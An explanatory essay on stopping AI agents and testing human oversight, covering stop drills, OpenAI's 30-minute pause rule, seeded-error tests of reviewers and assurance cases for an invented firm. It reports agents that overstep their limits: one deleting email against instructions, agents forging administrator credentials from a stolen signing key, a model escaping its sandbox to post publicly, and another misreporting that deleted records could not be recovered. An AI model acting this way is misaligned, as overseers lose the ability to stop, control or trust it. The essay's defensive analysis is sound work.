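In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an AI agent to stop deleting her email, and it kept going. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that she ran on a Mac mini and controlled by chat. The published accounts rely on her own posts on X, which Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to make room for more, and the agent lost her instruction to wait. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

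It is unclear how much email she lost. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages. The researcher Kate Crawford told an industry conference that it had deleted the entire inbox, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* raises the possibility that none of it was real. That seems unlikely, since an alignment director has little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake, but the case rests on one person's posts and screenshots.

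The screenshots show that Yue first wrote "do not do that" and then sent several commands to stop, but never the word "stop" by itself. Another user told her that "stop" alone would have aborted the task, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were waiting. OpenClaw's documentation now lists about 20 English phrases that abort a task when sent alone. "Do not do that" is one of them, but it may not have worked in February. Someone watching her email disappear shouldn't have to remember the right wording. She needs a button that ends the process and works from wherever she is.

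Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a rule to its memory to get her approval before acting. But this rule was only another instruction, and the agent could still delete email. Yue wanted only suggestions, so it would have been safer to let the agent read her messages but not delete them.

### What a stop has to reach

Killing the processes on one computer was apparently enough in Yue's case. At the invented firm, an agent may have set other things in motion before anyone stops it:

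| What may keep going | Example | What the stop must do |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | A script that the agent started is still deleting records | End the script as well as the agent |
| Delegated agents | A second agent is working through half of the list | Find and halt every agent that the first one started |
| Credentials | A password or access key still opens the customer database | Cancel it, along with any copies or new ones |
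| Scheduled jobs | The clean-up job runs every minute | Suspend the job |
| Queued actions | The mail server holds 30 outgoing messages | Hold or remove them |

If the responder stops only the agent 20 minutes after the first deletion, she saves none of the 400 records it has already deleted. By then the firm has lost 100 of them, and the clean-up job will erase the other 300 over the next 15 minutes.

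A stop command can also do different things in different products. According to *Slash commands*, OpenClaw's command reference, "/stop" aborts the current run. In Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, which covers a different agent, the same command kills all running background processes, while users manage queued prompts with other commands. OpenClaw's *Sub-Agents* describes background helpers started by an agent, which have their own sessions and a separate stop command. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a user detach a session and free her terminal while the agent keeps working. An overseer who switches between these products could easily think she has stopped more than she has.

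Credentials are particularly hard to revoke effectively if an agent can get new ones. By 8 July 2026, OpenAI had revoked the credentials that its agents were misusing on an internal service. Five days later, agents obtained the service's signing key and forged administrator credentials. Revoking credentials one at a time achieves little against an agent that can issue its own, so stopping it would also require replacing the key.

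### Acknowledged and confirmed stops

A stop is acknowledged when the system reports that it has received or carried out the order, and confirmed when records the agent can't alter show that the activity has ended. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, illustrates the difference with an imagined logistics system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through another service.

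An agent's own account isn't enough to confirm anything, including whether it has stopped, because the account can be wrong. Huang describes an investor whose coding agent deleted 1,206 records and then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover them.

At the invented firm, the message "session halted" would count as an acknowledgement. To confirm the stop, the responder would check that the database's own log shows no new deletions, that the database rejects the agent's credentials, and that the clean-up job is no longer running. The firm should measure the stopping time to the last harmful action in those logs, not to the moment the responder pressed the button.

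Eurasia Review's article counts confirming that a stop worked as part of the intervention time. A stop can prevent harm before anyone confirms that it worked, but a late check leaves too little time for a second attempt. If the responder has 15 minutes and discovers at minute 14 that the stop has failed, she can do little in the remaining minute. The article recommends treating control as unverified and reducing the system's permissions when the records are missing, which seems right for any system that could do serious harm.

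### Who may stop the agents and who may restart them

The responder also needs permission to act. If she has to wake her manager first, a five-minute decision may take 15 minutes. The invented firm could let any reviewer halt a single session and let the shift lead suspend all the agents. Previously, no named person had the authority to suspend them all.

Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a wrong restart brings the danger back. Whoever approves a restart should know why the agents misbehaved and shouldn't have a deadline that depends on the decision. Approval also has to come through a channel that the agents can't write to. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems. According to OpenAI, another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

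Permission to stop the agents is of little use to someone who expects trouble for using it. Suppose a needless stop costs the firm €5,000 in lost work and a serious leak costs €2 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above about one in 400. A responder who acts on such small chances will usually stop the agents needlessly. If her manager complains each time, she will learn to wait until she is nearly certain, which may be too late. The firm should therefore expect needless stops, and when it reviews them, it should also review cases where someone could have stopped an agent but didn't.

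Pressure to keep a test running can come from executives. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives they were worried about inadequate monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The report relies on unnamed employees and on messages that the newspaper saw. If it is accurate, a junior engineer at OpenAI might reasonably have wondered what would happen to her if she stopped a test over a doubtful alert.

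### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes such a decision easier. The rule allows half an hour to produce an alert and another half hour for responders to either show that a serious alert is false or pause the activity, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

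The rule's main strength is that it makes pausing the default. OpenAI expects staff to pause a run unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false, so they don't have to be convinced that something is wrong before they act. In June 2026, the responders correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue, which would have been harder to justify under this rule. The rule also protects the person who pauses a run, who can point to it if the alarm turns out to be false.

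Whether the two half-hours are short enough depends on the length of the window. OpenAI thinks its present monitors would have given a day's warning before the Hugging Face breach. If so, a pause an hour after the warning would have been in time. The same delay would be too late to stop the invented firm's clean-up job. The rule also sets no limit on how long the pause itself may take, even though the agents in July kept extending their access for hours after the final alert.

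If responders get many alerts and most of the serious ones are false, they may start to dismiss them just before the half-hour is up. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI ultimately wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems and a graded set of responses for misalignment in general. One could object that no person would then decide whether to stop the system in a particular case, and that people who never have to make this decision may lose the ability to make it. Users may also be tempted to switch the protection off if it often stops the system for no good reason.

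Eurasia Review's article takes the opposite view, that where events move faster than people can act, people have to set the limits in advance and a mechanism the AI can't change has to enforce them. On this view, a person exercises authority by approving the limits, much as an engineer does by choosing the size of a fuse.

A person's freedom to overrule an automatic safeguard isn't always an advantage. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. When the cooling system failed, the reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started within seconds. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and switched the pumps off. Over a third of the uranium core melted. But the accident is not a simple argument for leaving everything to machines, because the automatic protection had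 its own failures. A relief valve had jammed open, and maintenance workers had left other valves closed.

Automatic stopping probably strengthens human control if people choose what triggers it, are told of every stop, and are the only ones who can restart the system. A needless pause usually wastes time, while failing to pause may cause permanent harm, so it makes sense to give the system more freedom to stop than to restart. Automatic stopping replaces human control if the system also decides when to resume, or if nobody at the firm can explain or change the triggers.

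### The moral crumple zone

The person on duty may be blamed for a failure even when she never had enough time to intervene. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The pilots had more than four minutes to respond, and recovery was at first fairly simple in theory. But when the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning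 stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, within days of the Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not blameless, but the car's alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to use it to prevent the crash.

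Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

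Organisations can also blame the algorithm. According to Ahmed, Crawford calls this "accountability laundering". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly objects to describing OpenAI's model as having gone "rogue". Blaming the operator or the model draws attention away from the people who designed the arrangement.

At the invented firm, the calculation of the window shows that no decision by the responder could have saved the first records. But the log would show that she received an alert and spent five minutes deciding while the clean-up job began erasing data, so people could easily conclude that she was too slow. If the firm does the calculation before an accident and keeps it on file, it will be much harder to blame her afterwards.

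### Stopping without doing more harm

A sudden stop can cause harm, for example by interrupting one of the invented firm's agents halfway through moving a customer's data. At Three Mile Island, the reactor still needed cooling after it had shut down. According to All Things How, killing OpenClaw's central process in the wrong way can leave helper agents without a parent and lose messages waiting from other systems.

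The firm therefore needs to define a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without doing harm while people find out what happened. For its agents, that might mean they can't begin new changes, every half-finished change is either completed or reversed, and the clean-up job is put on hold. The system should also preserve its logs. Customers will still need answers, so some staff must be able to provide a basic service without the agents.

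The firm should write down in advance how to stop the system for each kind of harm, so that the responder doesn't have to work it out during an emergency. An agent that is slowly miscategorising complaints can finish its current task before it halts. If an agent is sending records to a stranger, the firm should cut the connection at once and repair any damaged accounts later.

### The stop drill

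According to Straight Arrow, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A firm can have that ability on paper and still fail to use it in time, and a drill is the best way to find out whether it would.

Suppose the invented firm has put a responder on the night shift and now expects a stop to take 12 minutes. To test this, the firm gives an agent a set of fake customer records and has the agent start deleting them on a busy night. The responders don't know about the drill, but one manager does and can end it if a real emergency occurs. The firm measures the time from the first deletion to the last one in the database log, including any deletions by delegated agents. Someone then checks that the system has reached its safe state.

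Drills should use a realistic load because a stop that works on ten agents may not work on thousands. Yue's instruction worked for weeks on a test inbox but failed on a real one. Some drills should also include a partial failure, such as a paging service that is down, a helper agent that ignores the order to stop, or a responder who has only her phone. If the firm always tests the stop with everything else working, it won't know what happens when something else fails too.

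Five drills might take 11, 12, 12, 13 and 21 minutes. The average, 13.8 minutes, is within the 15-minute window, but the 21-minute stop came too late. The firm should report that slow drill and its cause, perhaps the failed paging service, rather than the average. It could then add a second way of reaching the responder and run the same drill again.

A good drill result also goes out of date. A new model may work faster, leaving a person less time to stop it, and a new tool may give agents another way to continue after a stop. The firm should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model, adds a tool, widens agents' permissions or lets them delegate more work, and should do so before the change reaches real customers.

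## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A stop drill tests what happens once somebody has decided to stop an agent. The invented firm also needs to know whether its reviewers would recognise a harmful request. It can't learn this from its approval log, because the log doesn't record which requests were harmful.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether overseers catch errors. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer who catches nothing could pass it. The test costs more and requires people who know how to run experiments, and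 its results may not apply in another workplace.

They suggest combining the checklist with testing, for instance by testing only where the checklist leaves the answer unclear. That may be reasonable for a low-risk system, but the invented firm claims that its reviewers stop at least 95% of harmful transfers, and a checklist can't confirm a percentage. They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight, so the firm should set the pass mark before it sees the results.

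### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already use seeded errors on a large scale to test their security screeners. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how software tests baggage screeners by adding a picture of a threat to between 1% and 4% of bag images. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was artificial. If it was, she examines the image again without the added picture; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

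The researchers analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the artificial threats also did better in the covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

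But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the artificial threats. A screener who scores 90% on TIP will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. TIP is therefore good for comparing screeners or years, but less good for estimating how many real threats get through. The invented firm has to make this harder kind of estimate to support its claim of 95%.

The artificial threats may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Scores at the European airport also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

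TIP also doesn't measure false alarms. The system at this airport counted how many other bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Nobody could tell from the count how often a screener had suspected a weapon that wasn't there.

### A seeded-error test at the invented firm

The firm could adapt the airports' method in five steps:

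1. *Choose the faults.* The firm starts from its list of hazards, such as an agent sending records to an unapproved address, and picks several ways in which each could happen. One agent might misread a customer's request, while another obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in an email.
2. *Make them realistic.* Staff build the cases from real sessions that nearly went wrong. An experienced reviewer who won't take the test then tries to pick them out from ordinary sessions, and the staff rework any that stand out.
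3. *Insert them unannounced.* Reviewers know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. If about ten harmful sessions a day occur naturally, the firm might add two.
4. *Record what happens.* The firm notes which cases the reviewers stop and how long they take. Someone also investigates every real request that they refuse, to find out how many were harmless.
5. *Remove the cases before they do harm.* The files contain invented customers, and a network rule sends them to a dummy mail server. After the reviewer decides, the system tells her that the case was a test and deletes it from the customer database.

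The firm also has to decide where to insert the cases. If it puts them straight into the reviewers' queue, it tests only the reviewers. Staging whole sessions also tests the monitor, which may miss a case and so keep it from reaching a reviewer. The oversight claim covers every harmful transfer that gets past the filter, so the firm needs whole sessions to test it. The firm can also insert cases into the queue to find out which part failed.

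Test cases can be hidden in real work even where mistakes can kill. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one. The researchers gave the patients invented names and record numbers and blocked the cases from any official interpretation. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only if she tried to file an abnormal report on it.

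### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer could catch every seeded error by refusing every request, so the firm has to measure how well she tells harmful requests from harmless ones separately from how readily she objects in general. Signal detection theory offers a way to do this, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to AI.

The theory assumes that each request makes the reviewer more or less suspicious. Harmful requests make her more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look odd and some harmful ones look routine, so the two groups overlap. She objects when her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her skill is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d-prime"). It can be calculated from her results:

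d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. For a reviewer who stops 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

A d′ of zero would mean that she refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. Here is how she compares with three colleagues:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
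|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Bea | 95% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Carl | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Dina | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |

Bea stops many more harmful requests than Carl because she objects more readily, but she is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If Carl's manager told him to be stricter, he could match her results, including her false alarms. Only Dina is better at telling the two apart. To reach her level, the others would need something that makes harmful requests easier to recognise, such as training or a screen that shows who owns the address.

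The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the invented firm, about 192 requests a day wait for a reviewer. If nearly all are harmless, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 38 a day at Bea's false alarm rate and about ten at Anna's. The firm might accept 38 wrong refusals a day to prevent a large leak, but it should make that decision itself rather than leave it to whoever is on shift.

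The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, which may not be true. It also gives no finite d′ if a reviewer catches everything, because z(1) is infinite. With few cases, the firm is better off reporting the two rates and treating d′ as a rough guide.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) by asking people to look for tools among other objects in pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

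*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that when targets are rare, people typically find a smaller share of them and are also less likely to raise false alarms. This suggests that people demand more evidence before saying they have found something. They also seem to give up the search sooner.

Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among their radiologists. When the 50 cancers appeared one at a time in daily work, where about 1% of cases were cancers, the radiologists missed 30% of them. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

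The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20% in daily work, although that difference could be due to chance. By the formula above, d′ was roughly 1.4 in daily work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a greater readiness to object may not explain the whole improvement. They also knew in the laboratory that they were being studied, which may have affected how they worked.

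A test full of errors therefore overstates how well overseers catch them. If the invented firm gave its reviewers 100 requests in a training room, half of them harmful, they might stop 88% of the harmful ones there but only 70% at their desks. The firm should also spread its seeded cases across different faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game with 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

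Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with tools but let half of the participants correct their previous answer. When tools were rare, participants who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of them, and those who could missed 10%. Apparently many had seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, so allowing corrections may help less with slower work. Still, the firm could cheaply hold each approved file for a minute and give the reviewer an "undo" button.

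Seeding can also make people better at finding real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers added extra displays that always contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays without raising more false alarms. But when there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared in the extra displays. A firm that seeds only misdirected files may therefore make its reviewers more alert to those but little more alert to other errors.

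In a simulation of breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases helped people find more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The participants had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling which cases contained one. Seeding may therefore change the performance it is meant to measure, so a firm that stops seeding after a good result can't assume that the result will last.

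### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose the invented firm stages 59 harmful transfers and its reviewers stop them all. If they really caught only 95% of such transfers, the chance of catching 59 in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. With 58 cases, the chance would be slightly over 5%. If the firm allows for one miss, it needs 93 cases. A higher rate needs many more, as the following table shows for a firm that stages two cases a day:

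| Catch rate to support | Misses allowed | Seeded cases needed | Time at two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 59 | 30 days |
| 95% | 1 | 93 | 47 days |
| 99% | 0 | 299 | 150 days |
| 99.9% | 0 | 2,995 | About four years |

The firm could finish the test sooner by staging more cases, but harmful requests would no longer be rare, and the result might overstate how well reviewers catch them. If the test takes five months, the agents or the staff may change before it ends.

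This standard is strict. Reviewers who catch exactly 95% of errors would pass the 59-case test less than 5% of the time, but reviewers who catch 99% would still fail it about 45% of the time. If the test used 93 cases and allowed one miss, reviewers who catch 99% would pass about 76% of the time. An assessor who sees 95 catches out of 100 has no reason to reject the firm's claim of 95%, but she can't confirm it with the confidence this standard requires.

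The firm also has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it plans for 59 but allows itself to continue to 93 after a single miss, reviewers with a true catch rate of 95% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

All these numbers describe the team. The 59 cases, divided among 17 reviewers, come to three or four each, which is far too few to judge anyone individually. Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed about 100 images each to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. If a manager disciplines a reviewer for missing one of four seeded errors, the reviewer may well have just been unlucky.

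The arithmetic also holds only if the seeded cases represent the real ones. If they are easier, the test will overstate the catch rate, however many cases it includes. Suppose half of the real harmful transfers happen through several steps that each look harmless, and reviewers catch 40% of these and 99% of the rest. They would stop about 70% of all harmful transfers. If the firm seeded only the easier kind, reviewers would still have a good chance of passing a 59-case test of the claim that they stop 95%.

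### Errors that the overseer adds

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee that the overseer improves the outcome, because she can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues count errors that people introduce among the risks good oversight should reduce.

Take an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2%, or 200, are wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but overturns 1% of the correct ones:

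- Wrong decisions she misses: 200 × 0.40 = 80
- Correct decisions she overturns: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98
- Total errors: 178, or 1.78%

She has corrected 120 errors and added 98, so the error rate falls only from 2% to 1.78%. If the firm installs a better system that is wrong only 1% of the time, and she still corrects and introduces errors at the same rates, she will miss 40 errors and add 99. That leaves 139 errors, compared with the 100 the system would have made alone. An improvement in the AI can therefore cause a reviewer who used to reduce errors to increase them.

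This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. At the invented firm, a wrong refusal makes one customer wait, while a wrong approval may send private records to a stranger. If a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the reviewer reduces the total harm by more than half, even though she barely changes the number of errors. The firm should therefore report the two kinds of error separately and say how it weighs them.

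To measure the overseer's effect, the firm has to compare outcomes with and without her. It can't let real leaks go ahead for this comparison, but it can record what the agent was about to do and have an expert judge both that action and the final result without knowing the overseer's decision. For actions that are easy to reverse, it could let a random half skip review and count the mistakes in each group.

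Green worries in part that oversight requirements may lead engineers to leave a guardrail weak because they expect a reviewer to catch the harm. Even a careful comparison of single decisions won't show whether this happened, so an assessor has to ask why the firm chose its guardrails.

### Mapping what the tests cover

Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving vehicles can't test every possible situation either. One method they use is a coverage map. They list the ways situations differ, such as the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other drivers, then generate varied tests and record which combinations of conditions they have tried and how often the system failed in each.

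In July 2026, an engineer with several decades of experience in this work applied the idea to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had just reported telling a model to post its results only on Slack, while the task's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub.

The engineer counted the test prompts that OpenAI had published for the relevant parts of the Model Spec. There were 47 for the general clause on whose instructions take priority, where the right answer was clear, but none for the clauses where it was open to argument. Those were the clause on when users implicitly give authority to a tool's output, which was the disputed point in this case, the four clauses on controlling side effects, and the two on asking for confirmation before an irreversible action.

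OpenAI says it uses internal tests to measure agents' behaviour, and those tests may well cover these clauses. The count is therefore evidence of a gap in what outsiders can check, but not necessarily in what OpenAI tests.

Those prompts test models, but a firm can use the same kind of map for its overseers. Suppose the invented firm's 59 seeded cases were distributed like this, and the reviewers stopped all of them:

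| How the harmful transfer arises | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a customer's request | 30 | 5 |
| A stranger hides an instruction in an email | 22 | 2 |
| Several harmless-looking steps combine | 0 | 0 |

The firm could truthfully report a perfect score even though it had no evidence about combined steps, which may be the hardest to recognise, and very little about the night shift. Stopping two transfers out of two is weak evidence, because a reviewer who stops only half of such transfers would stop both a quarter of the time.

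The firm should add more test cases in categories where it has little evidence and the possible harm is serious. It should also vary the details within each category. If it stages the same email with a hidden instruction 20 times, reviewers may learn to recognise only that email.

### Where seeded errors fall short

A firm can only seed faults that somebody has thought of. Before the summer of 2026, few people planning such tests would have staged hundreds of agents exchanging messages through a software service. The firm can add new kinds of fault it finds by reading random sessions or investigating near misses, but it will still discover some kinds only after they have done harm.

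Seeded errors also need an agreed right answer. Everyone at the firm can agree that customer records shouldn't go to a stranger, but they may disagree about whether a particular loan refusal was unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. If experts disagree about a case, a reviewer who "misses" the error may hold a different view.

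Seeded errors can show that reviewers are too unreliable to be the last defence against a rare catastrophe, but are unlikely to show that they are reliable enough. To support a catch rate of 99.9%, the firm's reviewers would need to go about four years without missing a seeded error. A permission limit that prevents agents from sending more than one record is easier to test.

Overseers may also learn that a test is under way, for example because a colleague mentions it or because the invented customers all joined the firm on the same day. It is more dangerous for them to mistake a real error for a test. Buser and colleagues warn that if screeners encounter threats only through TIP, they may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no artificial threat is present. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen 50 staged leaks and no real one could dismiss the first real leak as another exercise.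 The firm should therefore require the same response to every case.

The agent may also distort the test if it recognises that a session is staged. It may behave better than it would in ordinary work, or explain its actions more openly, which would make the reviewer's job easier. The firm can avoid this by replaying recorded actions instead of asking a live agent to misbehave. But a replay contains only behaviour that the firm has already seen or invented, so it can't test whether reviewers would catch an agent that adapts to them.

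## Assembling the evidence and having it checked independently

The invented firm now has a folder of results from its monitoring, stop drills and seeded tests. A client who opened it would still have to work out whether the results support the claim that reviewers stop at least 95% of harmful transfers. The firm can explain this to her in an assurance case, which is a written argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and states what would overturn the claim.

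Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power also write such arguments. When the argument is about safety, they call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea is newer in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and suggested safety cases as one way to do it.

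### The firm's case, and why it fails

The *claim* is the statement the firm wants others to believe. The *evidence* is what it has measured, and the *argument* is its explanation of why that evidence supports the claim. *Assumptions* are what the firm takes for granted in the argument. *Defeaters* are facts that would disprove the claim or invalidate a step in the argument.

The firm's argument is a chain, and every step has to succeed before the records leave:

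| Step | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the session | It examined 99.9% of sessions | Harm is no more common in the other 0.1% | Agents can send files with a tool nobody connected to the monitor |
| The monitor flags the harm | It flagged 80% of the harmful sessions it examined | The agents still behave as they did when the firm measured this | A new model writes out less of its reasoning |
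| A reviewer finishes in time | Reviewers finished 30% of these reviews before the harm | Every shift is fully staffed | A surge doubles the queue |
| She recognises the harm | Reviewers refused all 59 seeded requests placed in their queue | The seeded cases resemble real ones | None of the 59 combined several harmless-looking steps |
| Her order takes effect | Five stop drills took between 11 and 21 minutes | A stop is fast enough for every kind of harm | A transfer takes ten seconds |

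The first three steps are enough to refute the claim, because multiplying them gives about 24%, even if reviewers recognise every harmful request they see. Hiring more reviewers couldn't raise the result above 80%, because the monitor misses 20% of harmful sessions. The drills tested how fast someone could stop an agent that was deleting records, but a stop that takes 11 minutes is too slow to stop a transfer.

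The firm could truthfully advertise the perfect score on the seeded cases, but the score covers only the fourth step, and most of the 59 cases took place on the day shift.

### A redesign that could meet the claim

The firm has already considered the changes it needs. The mail server would hold every file addressed to an unverified recipient until a reviewer releases it, and a permission limit would stop agents from sending more than one customer's record. A slow reviewer would then make a customer wait instead of letting the file go, and the result would no longer depend on whether the monitor raised an alert. The new chain is shorter:

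share of harmful transfers stopped = share the server holds × share reviewers refuse

If the server holds 99% of them and reviewers refuse 97% of those, together they stop 96%. If a thief uses a falsely verified address to reduce the share held to 97%, they stop only 94% and the claim fails again.

The old results can't support the new argument, so the firm needs fresh evidence:

1. *A bypass test.* Someone who didn't build the mail server looks for other ways to get a file out, such as an old tool, a shared link or an address that an agent has just marked as verified. The network log shows what left.
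2. *Seeded tests of whole sessions.* 59 cases without a miss would support 95% overall. To support it separately for each of the three kinds of fault the firm has listed, it would need 177 cases, or about three months at two a day. Enough of them should fall on the night shift.
3. *Workload at the busiest hour.* Allowing for pauses, a reviewer can handle about 11 requests an hour at four minutes each, so the firm needs to know how often more than 11 arrive while she is alone.

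Even if the new case succeeds, about 180 harmful transfers a year will get through. With the permission limit, those transfers will contain about 180 records instead of more than 700,000. But an agent could send 4,000 files with one record each, so the limit has to apply to a whole day's transfers, not just to each file. The firm should add this kind of splitting to its list of defeaters and test it.

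### Guarding the model or trusting it

Much of the redesigned case would hold even if the agents behaved badly. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this approach to AI in general in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them very rarely, such as no more than once in a million demands.

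Testing alone can't realistically establish a rate that low. By the same calculation that gave 59 seeded cases for 95%, the firm would need about three million cases without a failure, which would take about 4,100 years at two a day. In traditional engineering, a thorough understanding of how the system works compensates for the limits of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and can't readily see how it works inside. They therefore want designers to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that check what it does.

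The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to build confidence in the model itself through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. The best argument for it is that a guard has to recognise harm, and may need AI to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, since a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles. They describe a spectrum between the two approaches and suggest that guards which use AI should have simpler guards of their own. At the invented firm, ordinary software can count the records in a file, but checking whether the customer really asked for it requires understanding an email, which the redesign leaves to a reviewer.

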